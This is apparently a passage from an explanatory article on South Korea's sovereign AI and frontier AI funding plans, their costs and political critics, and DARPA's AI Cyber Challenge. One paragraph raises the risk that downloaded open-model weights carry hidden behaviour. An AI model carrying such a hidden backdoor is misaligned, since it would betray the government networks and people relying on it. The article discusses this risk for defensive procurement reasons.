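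Adapting an open model is the most awkward alternative for the ministry. LG's target is 80 per cent of GLM 5.3's performance on CyberGym, so an agency that installed GLM 5.3 without adapting it would already be well above that target. In a Facebook post on 30 September, Bae acknowledged that many South Korean workplaces still use Chinese open models and said the sovereign models must become ones that people choose to use.

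A downloaded model's weights may contain hidden behaviour, a security risk that matters more in a tool that protects government networks than in an office assistant. The ministry ruled out using such a model for the security project by requiring South Korean technology. An agency could still use a Chinese model on public code, or to check the domestic one, at modest risk if it kept the Chinese model isolated.

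The Mythos-class programme is far more expensive than the security model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that, of the planned 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and the rest would pay for training data. Private companies would match the state's investment. The state's share alone is at least 150 times the estimated value of the chips it is lending for the security model.

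The ministry planned to invite applications in December, once the budget had passed, and to choose the recipients around February 2027 (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). The National Assembly voted on 2 December, and next year's AI total is 9.4 trillion won. Companies and academics responded that the government should also buy domestic AI (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The same applies to the security model, which will need paying users once state support ends.

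The ministry's vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said in October that matching the leading American companies was unrealistic and that the programme aimed to come close to China's best open models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). South Korea can already download those models. If the programme meets its aim, most of its security value will therefore come from insurance in case China stops publishing models, and from the expertise that South Korean developers gain. These benefits are real, but 4.7 trillion won is hard to justify on cybersecurity grounds alone. Bae and Ryu also present the programme as an investment in the wider economy.

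The programme also has political opponents. At a parliamentary audit on 23 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put its total cost at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that it could give one group an exclusive privilege and put pressure on companies to contribute. Bae answered that, to avoid favouring particular companies, the ministry had dropped its original plan to give the work to the two finalists of the sovereign model project. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, adds that the ministry had not decided what legal form the investment would take.

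### A competition for systems in the United States

While the other governments Park mentions are investing in domestic models, the US government has tried something closer to Kim's idea. Its defence research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a $29.5 million competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Competitors could use commercial models, so they competed mainly on how well they built the systems around them. Team Atlanta won, and Microsoft says several of the team's members later joined the group that built MDASH.

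DARPA's prize money was roughly 40 billion won, not much more than the estimated value of the chips South Korea is lending to the consortium. DARPA could leave the models to private companies because the leading ones were American, and no foreign government could cut off access to them. South Korea doesn't have that assurance, but it has people who can build the kind of systems entered in the contest. Team Atlanta included researchers from KAIST and POSTECH, and Theori's team came third. All three organisations now belong to Naver Cloud's consortium.
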